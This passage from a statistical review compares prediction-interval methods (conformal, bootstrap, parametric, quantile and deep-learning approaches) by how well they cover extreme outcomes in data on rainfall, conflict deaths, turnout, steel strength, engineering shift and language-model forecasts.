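Suppose 5% of both real and generated samples lie beyond a radius of u = 10, but the tail index is 2 for the real data and 4 for the generated data. A generated sample lies beyond 20 with probability 5% × 2^(−4) = 0.31%. A real sample lies beyond 40 with the same probability, 5% × 4^(−2) = 0.31%, so the method moves a generated sample at 20 to 40. It does not move samples inside u, and it never moves a sample inward.

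Cherkaoui and colleagues trained each model on 25,000 samples and fitted the repair with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated ones. They measured, on a logarithmic scale, how far the share of generated values above a threshold differed from the share of real values above it.

| Data | Numbers per sample | Real samples for evaluation | Rarest event tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two simulated heavy-tailed sets | 150 | 5 million each | 0.001% |
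| Hourly rain in US cities, east and west | 150 | 65,000 each | 0.1% |
| US wildfire sizes | 1 | 1 million | 0.01% |

On the simulated data, the standard diffusion models were reasonably accurate up to about the 99.99th percentile but produced too few values beyond it. The repair restored much of the missing tail and also greatly improved the results for rainfall. For wildfires, it produced too many very large fires because the true tail wasn't quite a power law. Each result comes from a single run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

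The experiments also show that a model can have a realistic tail without learning it from the data. One competing model started from heavy-tailed noise instead of normal noise. On the simulated data, its far tail was almost the same after training as with all the network's weights set to zero. The tail came almost entirely from the noise, so a good score for tail frequency was not evidence that the network had learned it.

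Radial Tail Repair corrects how often extremes occur and how large they are, the two things tail calibration checks. It doesn't correct their direction, so if the model puts heavy rain in the wrong cities, the repair makes that rain heavier. These experiments also didn't include forecasts for particular days. They show that the repaired models produce extremes at a more realistic rate, but not that the models' intervals would contain the extremes that occur.

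### Inputs outside the training range

Intervals can also fail when the inputs, rather than the outcomes, are more extreme than any in the data. Suppose a river model was fitted to data with no more than 80 mm of rain in a day, and a storm brings 100 mm. The resulting level might be unremarkable in a long record of the river, but the model's data include no examples of how the river responds to that much rain.

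Beyond the range of the data, the forecast depends on the type of model. A random forest predicts the same level for 100 mm as for 80 mm, while neural networks typically continue in a straight line. Calibration doesn't correct either forecast, because all the calibration errors come from days with less rain. Fitting a GPD to the errors doesn't help either, since the GPD describes how large errors get under familiar conditions.

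In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) propose intervals that widen when the inputs fall outside the observed range. In the simplest version, they assume that the slope of each conditional quantile stays within the limits observed in the data.

Suppose that at 80 mm of rain, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the river level are 220 and 300 cm. In the data, each extra millimetre has raised the 5th percentile by between 0.5 and 2 cm and the 95th by between 1 and 3 cm. At 100 mm, the 5th percentile is then at least 220 + 20 × 0.5 = 230 cm, and the 95th is at most 300 + 20 × 3 = 360 cm. The 90% interval is therefore 230 to 360 cm, whereas a random forest would still give 220 to 300 cm. With enough data, the intervals for inputs within the range of the data don't change, because the bounds there equal the quantiles.

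The researchers tested 80% intervals on two data sets. In one, the task was to predict the mass of a tree's leaves from the area of its crown, and in the other, the age of an abalone, a shellfish, from its size and weight. The models were quantile regression forests and neural networks, with and without conformal calibration. When the researchers split the data at random into eight parts, all the methods had good coverage. When they held out a whole range of crown areas or shell lengths, the standard intervals covered too few outcomes in some of the splits, even with conformal calibration. The extrapolation-aware versions avoided this shortfall but tended to be too wide.

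A forecaster can use the gap between the upper and lower bounds for the same quantile to see before the storm that the usual coverage may not hold. The gap is zero where the data determine the quantile and grows as the inputs become less familiar. In the tests, standard intervals began to cover too few outcomes as the gap became large.

### Assumptions that data cannot confirm

Pfister and Bühlmann acknowledge that any mathematical guarantee for extrapolation relies on conditions that nobody can check. Their condition is about slopes where there are no observations. Similarly, an analyst can check whether the GPD fits the exceedances between the threshold and the largest observation, but not whether the same shape continues beyond that.

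Two checks can partly test an extrapolation. If the estimated shape changes a lot when the threshold moves, the GPD isn't yet a good approximation. Analysts can also apply the method to part of the data and test it against the rest, as Pfister and Bühlmann did by holding out ranges of the inputs and Pasche and colleagues did by shortening the calibration period. This shows whether the method extrapolates correctly as far as the full data set can verify. A method that uses three years of data and works at a level that 38 years can test deserves some trust, but going from 38 years to a 1,000-year flood is another extrapolation.

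Extrapolating from a fitted generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) can fail when physical conditions change. When a river overtops its banks, the water spreads across the flood plain and the level rises more slowly, so a GPD fitted to lower levels may overestimate the largest floods. If a dam upstream breaks, the level can rise far beyond what rainfall alone would cause, and the same GPD will underestimate the flood. River levels recorded before either event don't reveal the change, so the analyst needs to know the height of the banks and the condition of the dam.

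## What comparisons show about each family of methods

Comparisons of prediction interval methods usually report average coverage, on which the methods often look alike. Three experiments also report coverage by size of outcome. One is a simulation, one uses data on deaths in armed conflict, and one uses data on voter turnout. David Randahl and Jonathan Williams worked on all three and helped to develop one of the methods compared, bin-conditional calibration, so an independent replication would make the results more convincing.

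### Three experiments that group cases by outcome

Randahl and colleagues simulated cases with two inputs, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The logarithm of the outcome was normally distributed, with a mean equal to the sum of the inputs and a standard deviation of 0.5. They fitted a linear regression for the logarithm to 5,000 cases, calibrated the intervals on 2,500 and tested them on another 2,500.

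The same paper forecasts the number of deaths in each country and month from 2000 to 2022. The model is a random forest with 64 inputs, some based on the topics of news articles. The deadliest 1% of country-months account for almost 75% of deaths. The researchers split the data at random 1,000 times, each time using 70% for training, 20% for calibration and 10% for testing.

The third experiment, from the pintervals article by Randahl and colleagues, repeats the forecasts of county turnout 1,000 times, each time using a new random half of the counties for calibration.

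Each cell in the table gives average coverage followed by coverage of the high outcomes, for nominal 90% intervals. A dash means the experiment didn't include the method.

| Method | Simulation: all, top quartile | Conflict: all, months with deaths | Turnout: all, highest bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 90%, 64% | 92%, 52% | 90%, 77% |
| Bootstrap | 84%, 42% | 90%, 29% | 90%, 76% |
| Bootstrap of log errors | 86%, 82% | 92%, 51% | – |
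| Normal errors | – | – | 91%, 78% |
| Logistic errors | – | – | 90%, 77% |
| Log-normal | 90%, 82% | 94%, 63% | – |
| Negative binomial | – | 92%, 44% | – |
| Poisson | – | 90%, 32% | – |
| Quantile regression or forest | 90%, 82% | 99%, 89% | – |
| Bin-conditional (4, 7 and 4 bins) | 90%, 90% | 90%, 90% | 90%, 89% |

The three groups of high outcomes differ in how extreme they are. The conflict group includes every country-month with at least one death, about 13% of cases. Randahl and colleagues describe the four bins in the turnout experiment as roughly equal in size, but equal bins would give split conformal an average coverage of 86%, and its overall coverage was 90%. The highest and lowest bins, where coverage was poor, must together have held only about 20% to 34% of the counties.

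### The score of a correct forecast

In the simulation, correct intervals score 82%, so that is the benchmark. The log-normal intervals assume the distribution that generated the data, and their regression has the right form.

The formula for the expected misses of a correct forecast gives the same answer. If p is the correct probability that a case falls in the top quartile, then p averages 25% over the simulated inputs, and the smaller of p and 5% averages about 4.5%. The intervals are therefore expected to miss 4.5/25, or about 18%, of top-quartile cases, which leaves about 82% coverage.

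In the top quartile, a correct forecast covers 82% of outcomes, which is already below the 90% target. Split conformal prediction covers 64%, so it is 18 points below a correct forecast, although it is 26 points below the target. Quantile regression matches the correct forecast. Bin-conditional calibration covers 90%, 8 points more than the correct forecast, which it can do only by extending many of its intervals above the 95th percentile.

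A correct forecast also covers 82% of the lowest quartile, where split conformal prediction covers 99%. The paper shows interval widths only in plots, but they can be calculated from the simulation's design. Split conformal intervals extend about 2.8 on either side of every prediction. The width of a correct log-normal interval is about 1.8 times the prediction, so it rises from 1.8 for the smallest predictions to 13.6 for the largest. Excluding impossible negative values, the average width is about 5.2 for split conformal prediction and 5.4 for the log-normal intervals. These averages are nearly equal, so almost all of the 18-point difference comes from how the methods allocate width across predictions.

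The true distribution of deaths or turnout is unknown, so the real data have no such benchmark. If intervals cover 52% of months with deaths, we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from faults in the intervals and how much from violence that no model could have predicted.

### Intervals of constant width

On the conflict data, split conformal prediction covered 98% of months without deaths and 52% of months with deaths. Given its 92% average coverage and deaths in 13% of cases, its coverage of months with deaths could not have been lower than about 40%. The bootstrap covered every month without deaths and 29% of months with deaths, so all its misses were in months with deaths. When the researchers divided the data by date instead of at random, split conformal prediction and the alternatives again covered too many months without deaths and too few with deaths.

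In the simulation, the bootstrap's intervals covered only 42% of outcomes in the top quartile, which is suspiciously low. A method with 90% average coverage must cover at least 60% of the top quartile, and the bootstrap fell below that only because its average coverage was 84%. That average should have been close to 90%, because the bootstrap had 2,500 past errors from the same population, and about 90% of new errors should lie between the 5th and 95th percentiles of those past errors. The shortfall probably reflects how the researchers implemented the bootstrap for that experiment, since its average coverage was 90% in the two other experiments.

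On the turnout data, split conformal prediction, the bootstrap and the two parametric methods all covered 76–78% of the highest bin and 79–80% of the lowest. They differ in how they choose an interval's width, but each uses nearly the same width around every prediction. Assuming a normal or logistic shape for the errors makes little difference when the same errors determine the scale.

The cut points matter more. In the article's worked example, with a single split and a top bin that starts at 65% turnout, split conformal prediction covered 86% of the outcomes in that bin instead of 77%. The semiconductor intervals also covered extreme outcomes less often than average ones, so the pattern isn't limited to Randahl and Williams's data sets.

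### Assumed distributions and predicted percentiles

A parametric method works well at the extremes only if its distribution is right, and average coverage reveals little about whether it is. The Poisson intervals covered 90% of all country-months, exactly the nominal level, but only 32% of those with deaths. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, so for a forecast of 100 deaths its 90% interval runs only from 84 to 117, which is much too narrow for something as unpredictable as war. The negative binomial and log-normal distributions allow more variation and covered 44% and 63% of the country-months with deaths.

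Quantile forests did much better. They take percentiles of the outcomes of the training cases that a random forest groups with the new case. Their intervals covered 89% of months with deaths, and coverage was close to 90% in every range except the highest, months with 149 deaths or more, where it was 80%.

The quantile forests had an advantage, however, because their average coverage was 99%. When the chance of zero deaths is above 5%, the 5th percentile is zero, so an interval that starts there includes zero. For most country-months, even a correct 90% interval of this kind would therefore cover more than 90% of outcomes. The quantile forests missed no peaceful months, while some of the misses allowed to the other methods had to fall in those months.

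Their 80% coverage of the deadliest months may be close to the best a correct forecast could achieve, or well below it. The simulation doesn't show which, because it used a different distribution and a less extreme group.

Results for quantile regression also depend on how well the model learns the percentiles. In the solar flare study, two neural networks trained to predict percentiles missed more than half of the large flares. The simulation was far easier because it had only two inputs and a linear relationship on the logarithmic scale.

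### Separate calibration by size of outcome

Bin-conditional calibration covered 89–90% of the high outcomes in all three experiments, as its guarantee implies. Neither paper gives average interval widths as numbers, but the conflict paper's plots show that this method's intervals were the widest on the conflict data.

In the simulation's design, sets built with four bins can extend about 5.3 above the prediction, compared with 2.8 for split conformal prediction. The top quartile starts at about 4.2 and the smallest prediction is 1, so every set includes some top-quartile values, compared with about 81% of the correct log-normal intervals. A user who takes precautions whenever a set includes any top-quartile values would take them every time.

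The experiments also score the method on the same bins it used for calibration, which favours it. With two bins, one for each half of the simulated outcomes, it covered 90% of the upper half. But it covered 100% of the third quartile and only 80% of the top one, slightly below the correct forecast's 82%. With six bins and separate pieces, it covered 88% of the top quartile.

*SimplexUQ* (You, Shi and Ou, 2026) compares conformal methods on predictions made up of shares that add to one, such as the probabilities of ten image categories. It groups cases by the model's prediction, so it doesn't measure tail coverage. On all 12 tasks, calibrating each group separately gave more even coverage across those groups than BatchMVP, which adjusts its intervals for many overlapping groups at once. But BatchMVP gave more even coverage across overlapping groups on five of the tasks. A fairer test of bin-conditional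 calibration would likewise include outcome ranges that don't match its bins.

### Groups known before the outcome

Grouping cases by prediction gives a clearer benchmark, since a correct forecast should cover 90% of every group, but it doesn't measure tail coverage. Boruah compared seven methods this way on the steel data. The table shows how the five with average coverage near 90% did on the quarter of samples with the highest predicted strength. Widths are in megapascals (MPa).

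| Method | Average coverage | Average width | Coverage, strongest quarter | Width, strongest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 88.7% | 72.8 | 73.9% | 89.1 |
| Split conformal | 91.8% | 97.9 | 75.8% | 97.9 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 92.0% | 200.3 | 81.6% | 341.9 |
| Normalized conformal | 90.6% | 95.0 | 87.2% | 169.5 |
| Separate calibration by predicted strength | 93.0% | 106.5 | 93.5% | 200.5 |

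A Gaussian process treats the unknown relationship as a random function and calculates which functions fit the data. Its intervals for the strongest steels were the narrowest and had the lowest coverage. They widened a little where predictions were high, but the errors there grew much more.

The normalized method, which scales each interval by a second model's estimate of the local error, raised coverage of the strongest quarter by 11 points compared with split conformal prediction, with slightly narrower intervals on average. It narrowed the intervals for weaker steels, which had been wider than necessary, and widened them for strong ones. Boruah trained the second model on errors from samples that weren't in the first model's training data. A model's errors on its own training data are too small, so using them would have made the method behave much like split conformal prediction.

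Conformalized quantile regression performed poorly despite its very wide intervals. Intervals 200 MPa wide and centred on the prediction were enough for 93.5% coverage, so the 342 MPa intervals that covered only 81.6% must often have been in the wrong place. The predicted percentiles were inaccurate, covering 76.5% of outcomes before calibration. Calibration then extended both ends of every interval by the same amount, about 22 MPa on average. The percentiles might have been more accurate with more than the 437 samples available.

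Separate calibration gave the most even coverage. Boruah attributes its excess coverage to the small number of calibration samples, about 22 per group. With so few samples, the rank rule uses the 21st smallest error, which Boruah describes as an effective level of 95.4%. But the expected coverage for that rank is 21/23, or 91.3%, so small groups explain only part of the excess, and the rest may be chance.

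SimplexUQ also shows that calibrating each group separately doesn't always widen the prediction regions. On photographs in ten categories, a single threshold covered 90.0% of cases overall but 54.2% in the worst group. Separate thresholds raised the worst group's coverage to 88.6%, and the average radius of the regions grew by 23%. When the task was predicting people's ages from photographs, the worst group's coverage started at 41.0%. Separate calibration reduced the largest gap from the nominal level to about 2 points, and the average radius shrank by 40%. The worst groups were chosen after scoring, but chance can't explain shortfalls of 36 and 49 points on data sets of 10,000 and 23,687 images.

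### Deep ensembles, Bayesian networks and dropout

Almost all the evidence for these three families is about average coverage. *What Conformal Selection Can Certify in CRISPR Off-Target Design* (Malekpouri and Lotfi, 2026) predicted how efficiently guide molecules direct a gene-editing enzyme to cut DNA. On 11,121 guides kept out of training, 90% intervals from a deep ensemble covered 91.1% of outcomes and those from dropout covered 91.9%. Split conformal prediction covered 90.3%, and a normalized version covered 90.5% with the narrowest intervals.

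Those results require each network to predict the scatter of individual outcomes as well as their mean. When Malekpouri and Lotfi built intervals only from the differences between the ensemble's mean predictions, coverage fell to 2.4%, with intervals less than one point wide on a scale from 0 to 100. In a similar comparison by Boruah, the spread of predictions from 100 decision-tree models trained on resampled steel data covered 65.0% of outcomes. Networks or trees can agree closely on the average outcome even when individual outcomes vary widely.

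Malekpouri and Lotfi don't report coverage separately for the most or least efficient guides, so their results could hide a large shortfall at either end.

#### Tests under changed conditions

Engineers often need predictions for conditions that are missing from their data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven data sets with 95% intervals. It compared random splits with two kinds of shift: a mild shift, in which the test cases overlap the training cases but are concentrated at one end, and a severe shift, in which the test conditions are new.

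Depending on the data set, the test cases involve older concrete, buildings with more glass, hotter days, faster ships, a new type of engine fault or a later season. None of these shifts is defined by the outcome. The table shows average coverage over the seven data sets. The third column gives coverage in the worst subgroup of each data set, and the last gives interval width as a share of the outcome's full range.

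| Method | Random split | Mild shift | Worst subgroup, mild shift | Severe shift | Width, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
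| Conformalized quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |

Under severe shift, the methods with the highest coverage also had the widest intervals. On one data set, a Gaussian process with default settings covered every outcome, but its intervals were twice as wide as the outcome's range. Tuning the model on the training data reduced both coverage and width on that data set but raised coverage from 8% to 48% on another.

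The deep ensemble's intervals were too narrow, but they were wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 between width and error. Rescaling them with data from the new conditions might therefore restore coverage. Rescaling would help less with split conformal intervals, which have the same width everywhere.

The yacht data come closest to a test on extreme outcomes. The models learned the water resistance of hulls at lower speeds and then predicted it at higher speeds, where it rises steeply. Every method based on decision trees, including those with conformal calibration, covered 0% of the test cases, because their forecasts stayed flat beyond the training data, as the random forest's did in the rainfall example. Speed was an input, so these extremes were foreseeable, and a correct forecast would have covered 95% of them.

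Recalibrating on cases from the new conditions can help. In the gene-editing study, intervals calibrated on one enzyme and cell type covered between 1% and 51% of outcomes for others. Recalibrating with 50 measurements from each new condition restored average coverage to about 90%. But 50 measurements contain only two or three from the top 5% of outcomes, too few to calibrate that group separately.

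#### Coverage by remaining engine life

For one of their data sets, Lawal and colleagues grouped the test cases by outcome. The task was to predict how many more flights, or cycles, an aircraft engine would last, capped at 125. They reported the lowest coverage among five bands of remaining life, but gave detailed figures only for the conformal methods.

| Method | Average coverage | Worst band | Width |
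|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 96% | 90% | 0.66 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 95% | 85% | 0.54 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 91% | 0.74 |

The figures are for random splits without shift, and the nominal level is again 95%. The shortfalls are modest, but the paper's table doesn't identify the worst band. The worst band may not be engines with fewer than 25 cycles left, which matter most to a mechanic.

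These results also depend on keeping all the data from an engine together. When the researchers let readings from the same engine appear in both the training and the calibration data, split conformal coverage fell from 96% to 90% on average and from 90% to 78% in the worst band. The model predicted the calibration readings more accurately than it would those from a new engine, so the calibration errors were too small and the intervals too narrow. Splitting river levels from the same flood between training and calibration could cause the same problem.

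### Weather, flood and epidemic forecasts

AI weather ensembles have results for extreme outcomes, but only for one end of the interval. In the comparison on record temperatures, WeatherNext 2 missed far fewer records than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble but about as many as the statistically corrected one, so the results don't show that AI models are inherently better at covering extremes.

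The flood prediction intervals of Pasche and colleagues met or exceeded their 99.9% coverage target on average over the test period, so they must have covered at least 90% of the highest 1% of outcomes.

Average coverage is much less informative for the epidemic forecasts. DeepLévy's predicted 99.5th percentile was too low for 3.2% of the daily COVID-19 counts. If all of these were among the highest 5% of counts, the prediction would have been too low for 64% of that group. The TQA experiments on COVID-19 cases evaluated coverage for the worst-covered series, not for the days with the most cases.

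### Forecasts by language models

A language model can answer a question with a prediction interval without any calibration data. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The questions came from news articles published after the models' training data ended, and the models could search about 320,000 older articles.

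Average coverage ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Coverage fell as the true answer grew. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but most covered less than 65% of answers above 100,000, and several covered less than 50% of them.

A large number isn't necessarily an extreme outcome. A forecaster asked about the population of a big city already knows the answer will be in the hundreds of thousands or millions. Changing the units from dollars to thousands of dollars would move a question into a different group without making its answer more or less surprising. The results suggest that language models have trouble judging uncertainty about large quantities, but they don't show how often the models miss unusually high outcomes.

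Stating the desired level increased coverage. GPT-5.4's intervals covered 75.3% of answers when the instructions specified a 90% interval and 68.2% when they specified no level. Newer models generally had higher coverage than older ones from the same company, so models released since the April 2026 study may do better.

### The families side by side

The table summarises results at a nominal 90% unless stated otherwise. "By prediction" marks groups that the forecaster could identify in advance.

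| Family | Average coverage | Coverage at the extremes | Cost in width | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, constant width | 90–92% | 64% in simulation, 52% for conflict, 77% for turnout | Narrowest of the conformal methods in the simulation | Strong; several data sets agree |
| Bootstrap of errors | 84–90% | 42%, 29% and 76% in the same experiments | No figures | Moderate; the simulation result is doubtful |
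| Assumed distribution | 90–94% | 82% when correct; 32–63% for conflict; 77–78% for turnout | Depends on the distribution | Strong that the choice of distribution matters |
| Quantile regression and forests | 77–99% | 82% in simulation; 80% for the deadliest months; 40–46% for large solar flares | Grows with the prediction when it works well | Moderate; results vary widely |
| Conformal with varying width | 91–92% | 82–87% for the strongest steels, by prediction | From slightly narrower than split conformal to twice as wide | Weak; one small data set |
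| Bin-conditional conformal | 90% | 89–90% in its own bins, lower at the far end | Upper reach nearly doubled in simulation | Strong for the chosen bins, but from its developers |
| Gaussian process | 89% | 74% for the strongest steels, by prediction | Narrow on steel, very wide under severe shift | Weak; one small data set |
| Deep ensembles and dropout | 91–92% | Not reported by size of outcome | Slightly wider than normalized conformal | None for extremes |
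| Bayesian neural networks | 96% at a nominal 95% | Not reported by size of outcome | Moderate under severe shift, with 54% coverage | None for extremes |
| AI weather ensembles | Not comparable | 83–91% of heat records at or below the highest member | No figures | Moderate; upper end only |
| Extreme conformal prediction | At or above a nominal 99.9% | At least 90% of the top 1% when average coverage is 99.9% | Little more than split conformal at 99.9% | Moderate; one river |
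| Language models | 62–79% | Mostly below 65% for answers above 100,000 | Not comparable | Weak; large answers need not be extreme |
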